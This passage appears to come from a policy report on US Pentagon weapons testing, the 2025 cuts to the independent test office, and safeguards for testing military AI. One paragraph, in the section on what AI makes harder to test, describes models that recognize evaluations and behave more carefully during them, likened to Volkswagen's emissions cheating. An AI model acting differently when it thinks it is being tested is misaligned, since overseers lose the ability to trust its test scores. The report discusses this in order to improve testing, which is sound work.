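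However, some of the delays did not hold up deliveries to troops. The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, got its full-rate production decision more than seven years late, but DOT&E noted that deliveries were unaffected. The Army kept buying Patriot PAC-3 missiles for more than a decade without such a decision.

When testing did cause trouble, it was often because programs lacked what they needed to run the tests. Of 43 late Navy programs, 16 had problems carrying out their tests, many because a ship, a target or the weapon itself was not available. The Air Force's MALD, a small decoy that imitates an aircraft, had to wait for the only Pentagon range with the right electronic threats. The range also lacked qualified staff, so test data took more than two months to analyze and distribute. But the testing revealed two kinds of failure that, according to DOT&E, would otherwise have appeared on the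 first day of combat. With another range and more analysts, the same testing would have taken less time.

### Disputes between testers and program managers

GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) examined the same question from outside the Pentagon. GAO asked the military services which programs had been in serious disputes with the test office between 2010 and 2014, and they named 42 of 454, about 9%. Officials who disliked the office's demands had good reason to report their worst experiences, so the short list is fairly persuasive evidence that serious disputes were uncommon.

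GAO studied ten of the most significant disputes and concluded that the test office had valid concerns in all of them. Three of the disputes, over the F-35, a new aircraft carrier and the Navy's Flight III destroyer, had considerable actual or possible effects on cost or schedule. Settling the F-35 and destroyer disputes added hundreds of millions of dollars in costs. Service officials thought some of the tests went beyond what was necessary and did not account for limits on test resources. GAO's finding that the concerns were valid does not prove that every extra test was worth its cost.

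The destroyer is also among the better recent examples for critics who say testing causes delay. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reported that the ship should reach initial operational capability by the end of fiscal 2027, about three years late. GAO attributed the delay to changes in operational test plans. Later ships in the class are 55 months behind schedule for reasons unrelated to testing, including hiring, supplies and frequent design changes.

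Earlier testing may even save time. In 2020 GAO compared programs that had followed certain practices, such as testing a complete prototype before settling the design, with programs that had not. Schedule growth was about 30 to 40 percentage points lower in the programs that followed them, depending on the practice. Some of this difference probably comes from easier projects, since a team with a simple design can build a working prototype sooner. Still, this pattern would be unlikely if early tests usually slowed programs down.

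### Weapons that went to war early

Some weapons have been useful in war before passing their tests. Prototypes of JSTARS, an aircraft with a large radar for tracking vehicles on the ground, flew in the 1991 Gulf War. The test office later acknowledged that they had been useful there and in Bosnia. But it also reported, according to FlightGlobal in 1996, that JSTARS had not shown many of its required capabilities and had problems with its software, communications and airframe. The Pentagon approved production of 19 aircraft anyway. GAO's *Tactical Intelligence* (1997) concluded that neither the tests nor the Bosnia deployment supported full-rate production.

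The success of 1991 was a good argument for sending prototypes to a war but a weaker one for ordering a fleet. A few aircraft with specialists to look after them can be valuable even if ordinary crews could not keep 19 flying.

The Predator drone is a harder case for testers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* recounts that in 2001 the test office found the drone "not operationally effective or suitable". Weeks later the Predator was one of the best-known weapons of the war in Afghanistan. Inside Defense's *Predator UAV Given Poor Review* reported that the office had based its finding on tests from before that deployment, and that the Air Force's own testers disagreed and considered the drone troubled but good enough.

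Both groups had a point. By early 2002, one in eight of the Air Force's Predators had crashed within six months, according to the news site AccessWDUN (2002), and they could not take off in rain, snow, ice, fog or frost. That record would have been a scandal for a piloted aircraft, but a Predator had nobody aboard, and the Taliban had few weapons that could reach it. Commanders had no other aircraft that could watch one place for so long. The test office had judged the drone by requirements that mattered less in this war than the people who wrote them had expected.

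The unfavorable test report did not keep the Predator out of Afghanistan, because the law restricts full-rate production, not early use in war. This weakens the claim that testing causes deaths by delaying deployment, at least for weapons that commanders want badly enough to request.

Two urgent Army purchases show how even a little testing before weapons reach troops can help. One was a fuze that guides artillery shells by GPS. In 2009 and 2010 it worked 63% of the time, against a planned 87%, so engineers redesigned it. In 2013 the Army approved initial production based on successful reliability tests, and that year it sent about 1,300 fuzes to troops. The fuze passed its operational test in 2015.

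The other was Spider, a system of anti-personnel mines that soldiers control through a computer. The Army sent 66 systems to troops in 2009, the same year testers judged Spider neither effective nor suitable. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018) says troops reported only limited use of the systems. Spider's developmental tests had checked its technical requirements, with little emphasis on whether soldiers could operate it. After changes to the software and training, it passed in 2012.

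Ukraine has gone furthest in using combat itself as a test, and flying thousands of drones a month reveals faults that a test range would miss. If a fault appears in one flight out of 100, a series of 30 test flights has only about a 26% chance of showing it even once:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

An army that makes 10,000 flights a month will run into the same fault about 100 times. Somebody still has to work out the cause, which is difficult when a drone disappears, because a jammed drone and one with a dead battery look much the same from the ground.

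Rapid changes also suit these drones because few of them last long. Soldiers soon use up a batch of outdated attack drones, so the main financial cost of concurrency, repairing weapons already built, nearly vanishes. A bad batch still endangers the soldiers who rely on it, but Ukraine had good reason to accept that risk because it was already under attack and waiting would also have led to deaths.

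Learning in combat is much less useful for weapons that nobody expects to fire often, such as interceptors against ICBMs. AI software falls between these interceptors and drones. The military can replace it as quickly as a drone, but its mistakes can be harder to notice than a drone missing its target. If software picks the wrong building and the missile hits it, the military may record the strike as a success.

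## The Pentagon's independent test office and its reduction in 2025

If the military records a strike on the wrong building as a success, probably nobody will discover the mistake unless someone outside the program looks for it. For large weapons, Congress gave that job to the Pentagon's test office in 1983. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff by about two-thirds.

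### Why Congress wanted an outsider

The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to an August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The Pentagon objected to the idea.

Much of the anger behind the vote came from the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat in Vietnam. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* quotes a Marine who said that after some fights as many as half of the rifles had failed. The military had known about problems with jamming and ammunition but hurried the rifle to the troops without solving them, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

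Accounts of the office's founding usually also mention the Sergeant York. By 1983 the Army knew that the gun's prototypes broke down too often, but the worst results came in 1985, when the office already existed and could report them. The gun's early history does illustrate the general problem that Congress heard about tests mainly from the service that wanted the weapon.

### What the director can and cannot do

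The president chooses the director from civilian life, and the Senate must confirm the choice. According to the legal text in CustomsMobile's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president can dismiss the director at any time but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. This protects the director less than a fixed term would, though it makes a quiet dismissal difficult.

The office must oversee any program that will cost more than $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, or more than $3 billion to buy (Albon, 2025, *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*). The director can add smaller programs to the oversight list and has usually done so when Congress asked.

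The director has the most leverage before an operational test begins, because the test cannot start until the director approves the plan. A manager whose plan includes too few missile shots therefore has a strong reason to add more.

After the test, the director can only inform decision-makers, and the Secretary can approve full-rate production even if the report is unfavorable. In many programs, the limit on production before that approval is about 10% of the planned purchase, but the F-35 program built hundreds of aircraft in "low-rate" production.

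Giving the director a veto would have a cost too, since it might have kept the Predator drone out of Afghanistan.

The office also doesn't run most tests itself. It depends on military testers, who "ultimately answer to the service", as Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a research institute, told Responsible Statecraft. That chain of command is why the director reports separately to Congress. Grazier also thinks service leaders want weapons fielded quickly partly because they hope for jobs with contractors after they retire, though that motive is hard to prove.

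### The office's record

No public tally appears to cover all the weapons the office has judged since 1983. In fiscal 2004, the office found seven of 14 systems unsuitable and two ineffective. If those 14 were a random sample of all the systems it has judged, the true share of unsuitable systems could be anywhere from 23% to 77%.

There also seems to be no count of how often production went ahead after a bad report from the office. Caspar Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York, but the Pentagon approved 19 JSTARS radar aircraft despite the office's criticism. POGO groups the F-35 with JSTARS, because the Secretary and Congress kept funding it after the office reported serious deficiencies.

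Such a count would be hard to interpret anyway. The Army's Spider mine system failed testing in 2009 and passed in 2012 after repairs, so its later production would not show that anyone had ignored the testers. The office may also have its greatest effect on weapons that never get a bad report, because their managers know a hard test is coming and fix the faults first.

The office has had opponents in Congress as well as the Pentagon. A bill for fiscal 1996 would have abolished it, and a draft provision for fiscal 2015 would have required it to ensure that its work did not "unnecessarily impede" schedules or raise costs, but both attempts failed.

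### Hegseth's memo

Hegseth went further than either bill's supporters had managed to. In a May 27 memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to end all contractor support within seven days. Its senior executives went on leave immediately, and Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, became acting director.

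Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Salaries could account for only a small part of this. The largest reported reduction is 96 civilian positions, and even at $250,000 a year each, cutting them would save $24 million. Nearly all the rest would have to come from contractors and other test work.

The Pentagon has not published the review or the calculation behind the savings. In an August 2025 letter to Warren, it acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had taken part in its internal review of "redundancies and inefficiencies".

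Hegseth made a broader argument for speed than the memo did in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He had a point, since people can die waiting for a weapon. But a fault not found before battle is also an operational risk, and Hegseth did not estimate how the two risks compared.

Several unnamed sources gave Albon another explanation for the cuts, saying that the services had long resented the office and that its decision to put Golden Dome on the oversight list was the final provocation. Hegseth did not mention Golden Dome in the memo, and the sources may have had their own reasons for linking it to the cuts. Adding the project to the list was hardly aggressive, since its planned cost was far above the thresholds for mandatory oversight.

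### How large the cuts were

News reports have put the reduction at anything from "more than half" to 75%. Most of the disagreement comes from counting different groups of people:

| What the figure counts | Before the memo | Afterward | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions, GAO's table | 89 | 30 in June 2025 | 66% |
| The same positions seven months later | 89 | 45 in January 2026 | 49% |
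| Authorized civilian positions, GAO's briefing | 126, of which 106 were filled | 30 | 76% |
| Total staff, press count | 94 | 46 | 51% |

The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) best shows the change over time because it counts the same kind of position on all three dates. The larger starting figure, 126, appeared in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's reason for using both 89 and 126 is unclear. The larger figure may include people in subordinate units or people on loan from the services, whom Hegseth ordered back in his memo.

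Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that 82 of the 94 staff were civilians. The other dozen or so were presumably military. The memo allowed 15 military personnel, so the total staff fell by a smaller share than the civilian staff did. The press counted the one senior executive separately from the 30 civilians, but the memo seems to include that person among the 30, which would make the total 45.

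By January 2026, some groups had recovered more of their positions than others. The cyber group fell from ten positions to five, then rose to nine. The group for land and expeditionary warfare fell from 19 to four, then rose only to five. The air group had six of its original 14. The office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, but set up new units for space and cyber.

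### The shorter oversight list

The oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 in the four years before the cut. Critics often cite a fall from 251 to 152, but those figures cover only programs listed for operational testing, not those listed solely for live-fire testing.

The cuts may not have caused all the removals. Military Times reported that some programs had finished testing, the Pentagon had canceled or merged others, and the office had decided that some no longer needed its oversight. The last group is worrying because an understaffed office has a reason to decide that a program doesn't need oversight. The published figures do not show how many programs were in that group.

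The Army's new XM7 rifle, the intended successor to the M16 family, was one of the weapons that lost operational oversight. It fires a new, larger cartridge and has a computerized sight. The office's annual report had found that the rifle and sight together had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. A soldier with an XM7 would carry 140 rounds instead of 210, so POGO wanted a test of whether a squad with the new rifles fought better. The Army can still run that test, but it would no longer need the office's approval for the plan.

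The shorter list of programs partly offset the loss of staff. Before the memo, the office had about three programs for each civilian position in GAO's table. With 173 programs, it had nearly six per position with 30 positions and just under four with 45. These ratios understate the change because they exclude contractors, who had done much of the office's data analysis.

The list also included few efforts in the middle tier of acquisition, the route the Army used for the IVAS headset. In February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The law has never explicitly required the office to oversee this route, so the cuts alone don't explain the low number. But a smaller staff will find it harder to take on this optional work.

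### Whether the services can test for themselves

Hegseth did not say whose work he thought the office duplicated, but the obvious candidates are the military services, which each have their own operational testers. They run the tests, know the equipment and have often been blunt about its flaws. Navy testers called the F/A-18 too immature to assess, and the Army's experimentation center found the Sergeant York ineffective.

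In both cases, though, officials above the testers went ahead or reached a more favorable conclusion. The testers were competent, but their superiors wanted the weapon. A second office makes sense as a way to protect test results that someone in the chain of command would prefer not to pass on, even if it looks wasteful as a way to measure performance.

The services may also have less capacity to take over the work. In their August letter, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked how the Pentagon's plans for the office accounted for the services' own reductions in testing. The letter quotes a former Trump official who doubted that the office could do everything the law requires "with only…a couple of handfuls of people".

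### What GAO found, and what it did not

GAO reviewed the reorganization from January to June 2026 and found that it had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some had to oversee weapons they knew little about, and expertise in electronic warfare was especially lacking. A work stoppage on a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that manages much of the Pentagon's raw test data, cut off access to the data for about two months. Staff also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified programs.

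The reduction also left the office with less senior leadership. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in rank to two-star generals, which helped when they had to tell a military service that its test plan was inadequate. Lower-ranking staff took on the deputies' roles in addition to their own programs.

Most of the warnings about risk came from the office's action officers, the staff who follow individual weapons. They had just lost colleagues and taken on more work, so they were not neutral. But they were also the people most likely to know which tests nobody was checking, and records support much of what they described, including the lost positions and the interrupted contract.

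GAO did not find a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed because of the cuts. This is weak reassurance so soon after the memo. Suppose 14 weapons a year finish operational testing, as in fiscal 2004, and the smaller office lets a serious fault through in 5% of them. The chance that none slips through in the first year is

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49%

Even if the cuts were doing this much damage, there would be about an even chance of seeing no sign of it in the first year. A fault could also go unnoticed for years if troops rarely used the weapon. But nobody has measured how many faults the larger office caught that the services would have missed, so the size of the added risk is unknown.

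### Congress responds

Some of the objections came from Republicans. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, called the decision "surprising". *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that in June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee asked Hegseth to explain it and pointed to a growing need for independent testing, especially in cyber and electromagnetic warfare. GAO later found a lack of expertise in electronic warfare.

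Congress then tried to protect the office through its budget. Section 904 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the director to do the job. Another section bars the Secretary from eliminating certain cyber teams that support operational tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

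Capaccio reports in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth* that early in 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed on $336 million for Pentagon test activities, including the office, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. The request of about $318 million therefore did not yet reflect the promised $300 million saving. For fiscal 2027, however, the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. Section 904 does not define how much is enough, so Congress will have to decide when it passes the budget.

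The negotiators also told the Pentagon to report within 60 days of the spending bill becoming law on how it would meet its testing obligations. That instruction was not legally binding, and the Pentagon had not sent the report by May.

GAO made no formal recommendations but raised several questions for Congress. Lawmakers could write the middle tier into the office's legal duties, restore senior rank to its deputy directors, or give the Pentagon its own store of test data. The House's defense bill for fiscal 2027 has a section on the deputy directors, according to Bill Sponsor. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, and POGO reported in September that the House and Senate still had to agree on a final version.

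One provision in the Senate's bill, however, could make testing less independent. If the Pentagon sets up a proposed robotics command, its commander would become the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The commander could also buy limited amounts of prototype and test equipment. The services' testers have a similar role for other weapons, so the test office could still supervise. But the person in charge of testing drones would be a commander whose success depends on fielding them.

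### Taking down the public reports

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. A defense official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into profiles of American weaknesses.

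This concern is reasonable, because a model can read every report in minutes and track one radar's faults across a decade, which would once have taken an analyst weeks. But the argument is stronger for future reports than for old ones. Foreign intelligence services had 25 years to download the old reports, so hiding them now protects very little. POGO found that many of the files still opened on August 17 for anyone who had the address, and it posted copies.

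One law requires the director's annual report to have an unclassified version with no limits on distribution, and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. The Pentagon had also taken the reports down after the September 11 attacks. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Thomas Christie, a former director of the office, favored restoring them and pointed out that the director could put sensitive details in a classified version.

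The office has also restricted its current oversight list, dated July 2, 2026, to people with a Pentagon access card (DOT&E, *T&E Oversight List*, 2026). If the office drops another rifle from the list or adds an AI targeting system, the public may not find out unless Congress or GAO publishes the change.

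## Safeguards for testing in military AI procurement

Officials can set aside some safeguards much more easily than others. Hegseth could shrink the test office with a memo, but he could not cancel the laws that require operational tests. Most safeguards also date from a time when weapons changed little for years after they were built.

### Tests required by law

Legal requirements protect testing from schedule pressure better than other safeguards do. Neither a manager who is running late nor the Secretary of Defense can drop the operational test of a major weapon, although the Secretary can waive full live-fire tests. But the law restricts only full-rate production, so Lockheed could build hundreds of F-35s before the testers reported, and missile defense officials avoided the rule entirely. The Navy's engine-test law was better timed because it applied before full development.

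Full-rate production is a natural time to check a boat or an aircraft, since building the rest of the fleet costs a lot and takes years. But copying software costs almost nothing, and GenAI.mil spread across the Pentagon without any official having to make a production decision. A legal test requirement for AI would therefore have to restrict what officials may use a model for. It might let them use the model to draft supply reports after one set of tests, but not connect it to a targeting system until it had passed another.

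### Money held back until the results are in

Congress can counter budget incentives by withholding money, and no secretary can waive a condition in a spending law. Such a condition gave the Army a strong reason to run an operational test of the IVAS headset, but the money did not depend on the result.

This safeguard is harder to apply to AI because the contracts are smaller and more flexible. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed "other transaction" agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Such agreements are mostly exempt from federal purchasing rules, and they attract companies that don't usually sell to the government. But officials have to decide which protections to include in them. An ordinary contract includes many of these protections by default.

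GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including Project Maven. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which manages part of Maven, said the Pentagon initially funded the project without well-defined requirements so that it could get new capabilities quickly. They later found that they could not hold companies to the weekly deliveries they needed. They are now writing performance requirements for the models before they award follow-on contracts. If a contract does not specify how accurate a model must be, the buyer has little basis for refusing to pay when a test shows low accuracy.

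### Test data the company has not seen

As in DARPA's speech tests, an outsider can keep some of the test data hidden from developers. The Pentagon adopted this rule for AI in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which the test office wrote. The manual divides the data into four sets:

| Data set | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Developers and testers |
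| Validation | Check and adjust the model during development | Developers and testers |
| Test | Measure the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Judge the model in realistic conditions, including some unlike its training | Testers only |

The independent test set must share no items with the other data sets, and testers are supposed to add to it over time. This set protects against both dishonest and overly hopeful developers. In April 2025 the White House budget office similarly advised agencies to use test data that the seller cannot see and that resembles real use as closely as possible. That guidance exempts national security systems, so it does not bind weapons programs.

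Test questions are harder to keep secret when the model is commercial. If testers send questions to a model running on the vendor's servers, the vendor may keep a copy unless the contract forbids it. A later model trained on those questions could do well on the test without being any better at the job.

The manual is Pentagon policy, which a defense secretary can change. For programs on the oversight list, the director of the test office must approve exceptions, so managers can't excuse a program from the rules on their own. But the list has shrunk, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive Pentagon policies.

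### Trials by ordinary users

Soldiers who try a new system usually have less reason than its managers to hope it succeeds, so their trials are a good check on enthusiasm. In the IVAS project, soldiers found many of the system's faults about a year in. The safeguard then failed because the Army had not decided which results would make it stop buying.

In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of companies that develop products quickly. The policies called for user feedback in urgent purchases, but had no similar language for major programs or the middle tier of acquisition, which together account for most spending on weapons. GAO recommended written agreements on how users would contribute throughout testing. The Navy refused, saying its policy already had programs work with fleet operators to choose what to test. GAO replied that this did not guarantee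 continuing feedback.

A written agreement would help more if it also specified a minimum result and who could overrule it. In the middle tier, the law does not clearly require a user trial, so a secretary often has none to waive.

### Access to models and their data

A program manager or company can more easily hide a known weakness if testers can't see the data. Manual 5000.101 requires managers to give testers access to a model's training data and technical specifications. It also tells testers to help write the contract so that they can obtain details such as the model's parameters, the numbers set during training.

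Testers often get involved too late. Officials from nearly half of the weapons programs GAO reviewed in 2025 said they had not asked testers for input when they planned their purchases. Air Force testers said getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiations. A year's delay is especially damaging with AI, because the contractor may have replaced the AI model by then.

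A company that sells one model to millions of customers has little reason to reveal its training data to the military. Testers could still do a lot without that data, but they need the right to use a version that the company cannot change without notice, see records of what people asked and what the model answered, and return to the previous version.

Fast purchasing can leave out even these rights. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, told GAO that it bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract to meet a deadline. The contract did not let the agency require the company to test the tool after the purchase, and nobody had to waive a rule to buy it on those terms. The Senate Armed Services Committee, in its summary of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, proposed making contractors justify restrictions on technical data, which would strengthen the government's negotiating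 position.

### Review before fielding autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before full development and again before fielding. The directive requires realistic testing and a design that lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. After software changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible.

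The senior officials who conduct these reviews do not work for the program, so they can resist both enthusiasm and schedule pressure. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need, but not the legal review. The Pentagon does not publish the reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials have rejected or delayed a weapon.

The directive also exempts many weapons whose targets a person selects, even if software recommended the targets. A system like Maven can therefore influence thousands of strikes without the senior review required for autonomous weapons. Ordinary test rules and the laws of war still apply, but neither requires senior officials to examine how well people use the software's advice.

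In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a broader policy on "dependable" AI that applies across the ministry, not just to weapons. It requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their parts of the organization and calls for testing throughout a system's life. Like the American directive, it is a department's policy, so ministers can change it without an act of Parliament.

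### The AI rules in late 2026

The Pentagon's testing rules were weakest for the models it was adopting fastest. Manual 5000.101 took effect in December 2024, but it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It focuses on models that learn from labeled examples, such as software that recognizes vehicles in photographs. The test office planned to cover the other kinds once testing methods had matured, but no such update appears to be public. Under the manual, testers should plan for "hallucinations", even though it excludes generative models, which are the best known for producing them.

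Leaving out generative AI was reasonable in 2024, since a detailed rule based on poor methods could have given false confidence. But the Pentagon gave its staff the models before better methods were available.

The Pentagon also issued two guidebooks on developmental testing in 2025. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) came out in February, and one on autonomous systems followed in September (Department of Defense, 2025). Manuals set out what the Pentagon requires and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center. GAO notes that test guidance is generally not binding, so a manager can ignore a guidebook without a waiver.

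Congress can make binding rules, although the Pentagon missed the AI testing deadlines in the fiscal 2026 defense act. The fiscal 2027 bill could have a larger effect on autonomous weapons. The Senate committee's version would write the review process in Directive 3000.09 into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A defense secretary could then no longer abolish the process by issuing a new directive.

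The Senate committee's bill would also require ways for people to supervise and stop these systems, and records of how the systems selected targets. The test office would have to ensure that the systems worked in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses, which could show that several units had run into the same fault. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill's rules on testing and human oversight would apply before both prototyping and fielding.

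The committee's Republican majority accepted this language, which largely follows a Democratic bill. The same bill encourages the military to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons. It would also give the test office important new duties just as the administration wants to cut the office's budget.

A draft from the House Armed Services Committee contains sections on reporting AI incidents, deploying AI models rapidly and updating the policy on autonomous systems. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's version, and Congress had not enacted a final bill by early December.

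### What AI makes harder to test

Software with a narrow job can require relatively few tests. Suppose a vehicle recognizer's performance depends on five conditions, such as weather and distance, each with four settings. That makes 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings from any two conditions. Those tests can expose faults that come from one condition or from two acting together. The manual recommends this general approach, called combinatorial testing.

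Nobody can make a comparable list for a model that answers any question an officer types. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist because the systems vary so much. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's developmental-testing office, similarly describes comprehensive testing as challenging for many AI systems.

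Benchmarks can still measure how well a model performs particular military tasks. Testers could give a model 500 old intelligence reports and ask it to list every unit, place and date, then compare its lists with those of several analysts. They could not score a recommended plan of attack this way, because there is no reference answer to compare it with. Whatever the task, military benchmarks should report dangerous errors separately from the average score.

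People's trust in the model can cancel out an improvement in its accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of its answers and operators catch 90% of the mistakes. The share of answers that are wrong and get through is

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%

A better model is wrong in only 1% of its answers, but it writes so fluently and is right so often that operators catch only half of the mistakes:

0.01 × 0.50 = 0.5%

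The model has become twice as accurate, but more than twice as many wrong answers get past operators. To measure this, testers have to plant mistakes in realistic work and see whether operators notice them. The manual's rules for simpler AI already contain the basic idea, because they call for tests of whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react to it.

Since 2025, AI companies have also reported that models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. If a model is more careful when it recognizes a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Volkswagen's cars produced misleading emissions results because engineers wrote software that recognized laboratory tests and reduced pollution during them. A language model might learn to do something similar during training without anyone intending it.

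Military testers may find this problem especially hard to avoid because data from real wars are scarce and often secret, so testers have to invent some scenarios. The manual suggests using existing ones, such as those the Pentagon uses for planning, but a model might recognize these as exercises. Testers can remove obvious clues, mix test questions into ordinary work and compare the model's behavior in tests with a sample of its behavior in use. None of these methods proves that the model can't distinguish tests from real use.

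### Retesting a replacement model

Suppose operators use a model to identify the types of vehicles in drone images. Last month, they completed 299 independent, realistic trials without a dangerous mistake, which supports a success rate of at least about 99%, with 95% confidence. If the company then replaces the model, the Pentagon's 30-day target leaves little time to repeat the trials.

Nobody has yet tested the new model, but the testers still have the 299 images and can run them all through it overnight. Suppose it gives the same answer as the old model on 269 images and a different answer on 30. Operators who see the same answer on the same screen will probably make the same decision, so the testers can reasonably keep those 269 results. They then repeat the other 30 trials with operators.

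If those 30 trials also go well, the new model has roughly the same support as the old one, for about a tenth of the operators' time. If the testers had thrown away the old images and run 30 new trials, a perfect result would have supported a success rate of only about

0.05^(1/30) ≈ 90%

Other evidence from last month carries over to different degrees:

| Evidence from last month | What to do for the new model |
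|---|---|
| Images and correct answers | Reuse them if the company has not seen them |
| The old model's answers | Use them for comparison, and run every image again |
| Operators' decisions | Keep them where the answer is the same, and repeat the trial where it changed |
| Tests of data links and displays | Keep them if the surrounding software is the same, but check the new model's speed and format |
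| Tests against deception | Repeat them, since a trick that failed on the old model may fool the new one |
| Operators' knowledge of when to doubt the model | Retrain operators on the new mistakes |

Automated regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work, can do most of the comparison between old and new versions. The General Services Administration, which runs a chatbot platform for federal agencies, told GAO that it runs a set of performance tests on leading models and tracks the results over time. It uses the results partly to decide whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

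The method works less well for a model that writes paragraphs. Almost every answer will have new wording, so a person or a program has to decide whether the meaning changed. A program that misses 2% of the important changes adds an error as large as the ones the testers are looking for. Many models also give different answers to the same question on different days, so one matching answer does not show that the next will match.

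Frequent testing also gives weak models more chances to pass. Suppose the military wants a success rate above 99%, and 12 models in a row succeed exactly 99% of the time. Each has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 new trials without a mistake. The chance that at least one of the 12 does so is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Testers can reduce this risk by requiring longer test runs or by counting earlier failures against later versions that differ only slightly. The risk is greater if the company learns which items its model failed and adjusts the next version to pass them.

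Monitoring in use can catch some of what these tests miss. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, reviewers who check 1,000 answers at random should find about 30 mistakes instead of ten, too large a difference to blame on chance. But a unit that checks one in ten of its 500 daily answers needs 20 days to check 1,000. By then, a model that stays in use for a month has only ten days left, and the unit has used 10,000 answers. Monitoring is therefore a good way to find faults in AI used for office work, but a poor substitute for testing a targeting system before use.

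Manual 5000.101 calls for ways to detect such changes and return to an earlier version if performance gets worse. It also tells managers to decide in advance what will trigger more operational testing. These rules would work well for commercial language models if the vendor agreed to keep old versions available. Someone outside the program should approve the triggers, because a manager who sets them alone could choose ones that are unlikely to stop an update.

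### Continuous testing and an independent verdict

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, recommended more continuous testing in August 2024. According to GAO's 2025 review, the board wanted programs to design weapons to be easy to test, automate as many tests as possible and use the results to improve performance. It also wanted officials to use evidence gathered before a formal program begins, so that testers would not have to repeat the work.

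GAO similarly wanted testers to help plan a purchase and then test successive versions as designers improved them. Testers would use tools such as "digital twins", computer models of a particular weapon that use data about it. The Pentagon's rules required repeated rounds of testing for software programs, but for most weapons they required only cybersecurity tests to be repeated.

Major weapons need a faster process. In 2025 GAO found that the expected average time to deliver a first capability was about 12 years for 79 major programs, compared with 10 years for 82 programs in 2019. Late testing was one of many causes, but some of the delays in using test results were unnecessary. Air Force testers told GAO that they had traditionally not shared findings until officials signed the final report, which could delay engineers' repairs.

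Continuous testing is even more useful for AI, because the results of a large annual test might apply to a model that the Pentagon had already replaced. It also reduces the temptation to postpone testing until the money has run out. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

A tester who works with designers every week can start to share their hopes for the product. Like IVAS, a program with constant feedback may also never reach a point where someone has to decide whether the product is good enough. The F-35's reliance on simulation is also a warning, because a digital twin can repeat its designers' mistakes thousands of times.

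In a November 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make testing more adaptable and to reduce test oversight. GAO said the memo echoed several of the practices it had recommended, but it had not assessed whether the changes would solve the problems it found. GAO did not propose abolishing independent tests, and the Pentagon could have made testing more adaptable and gotten faster feedback without weakening oversight.

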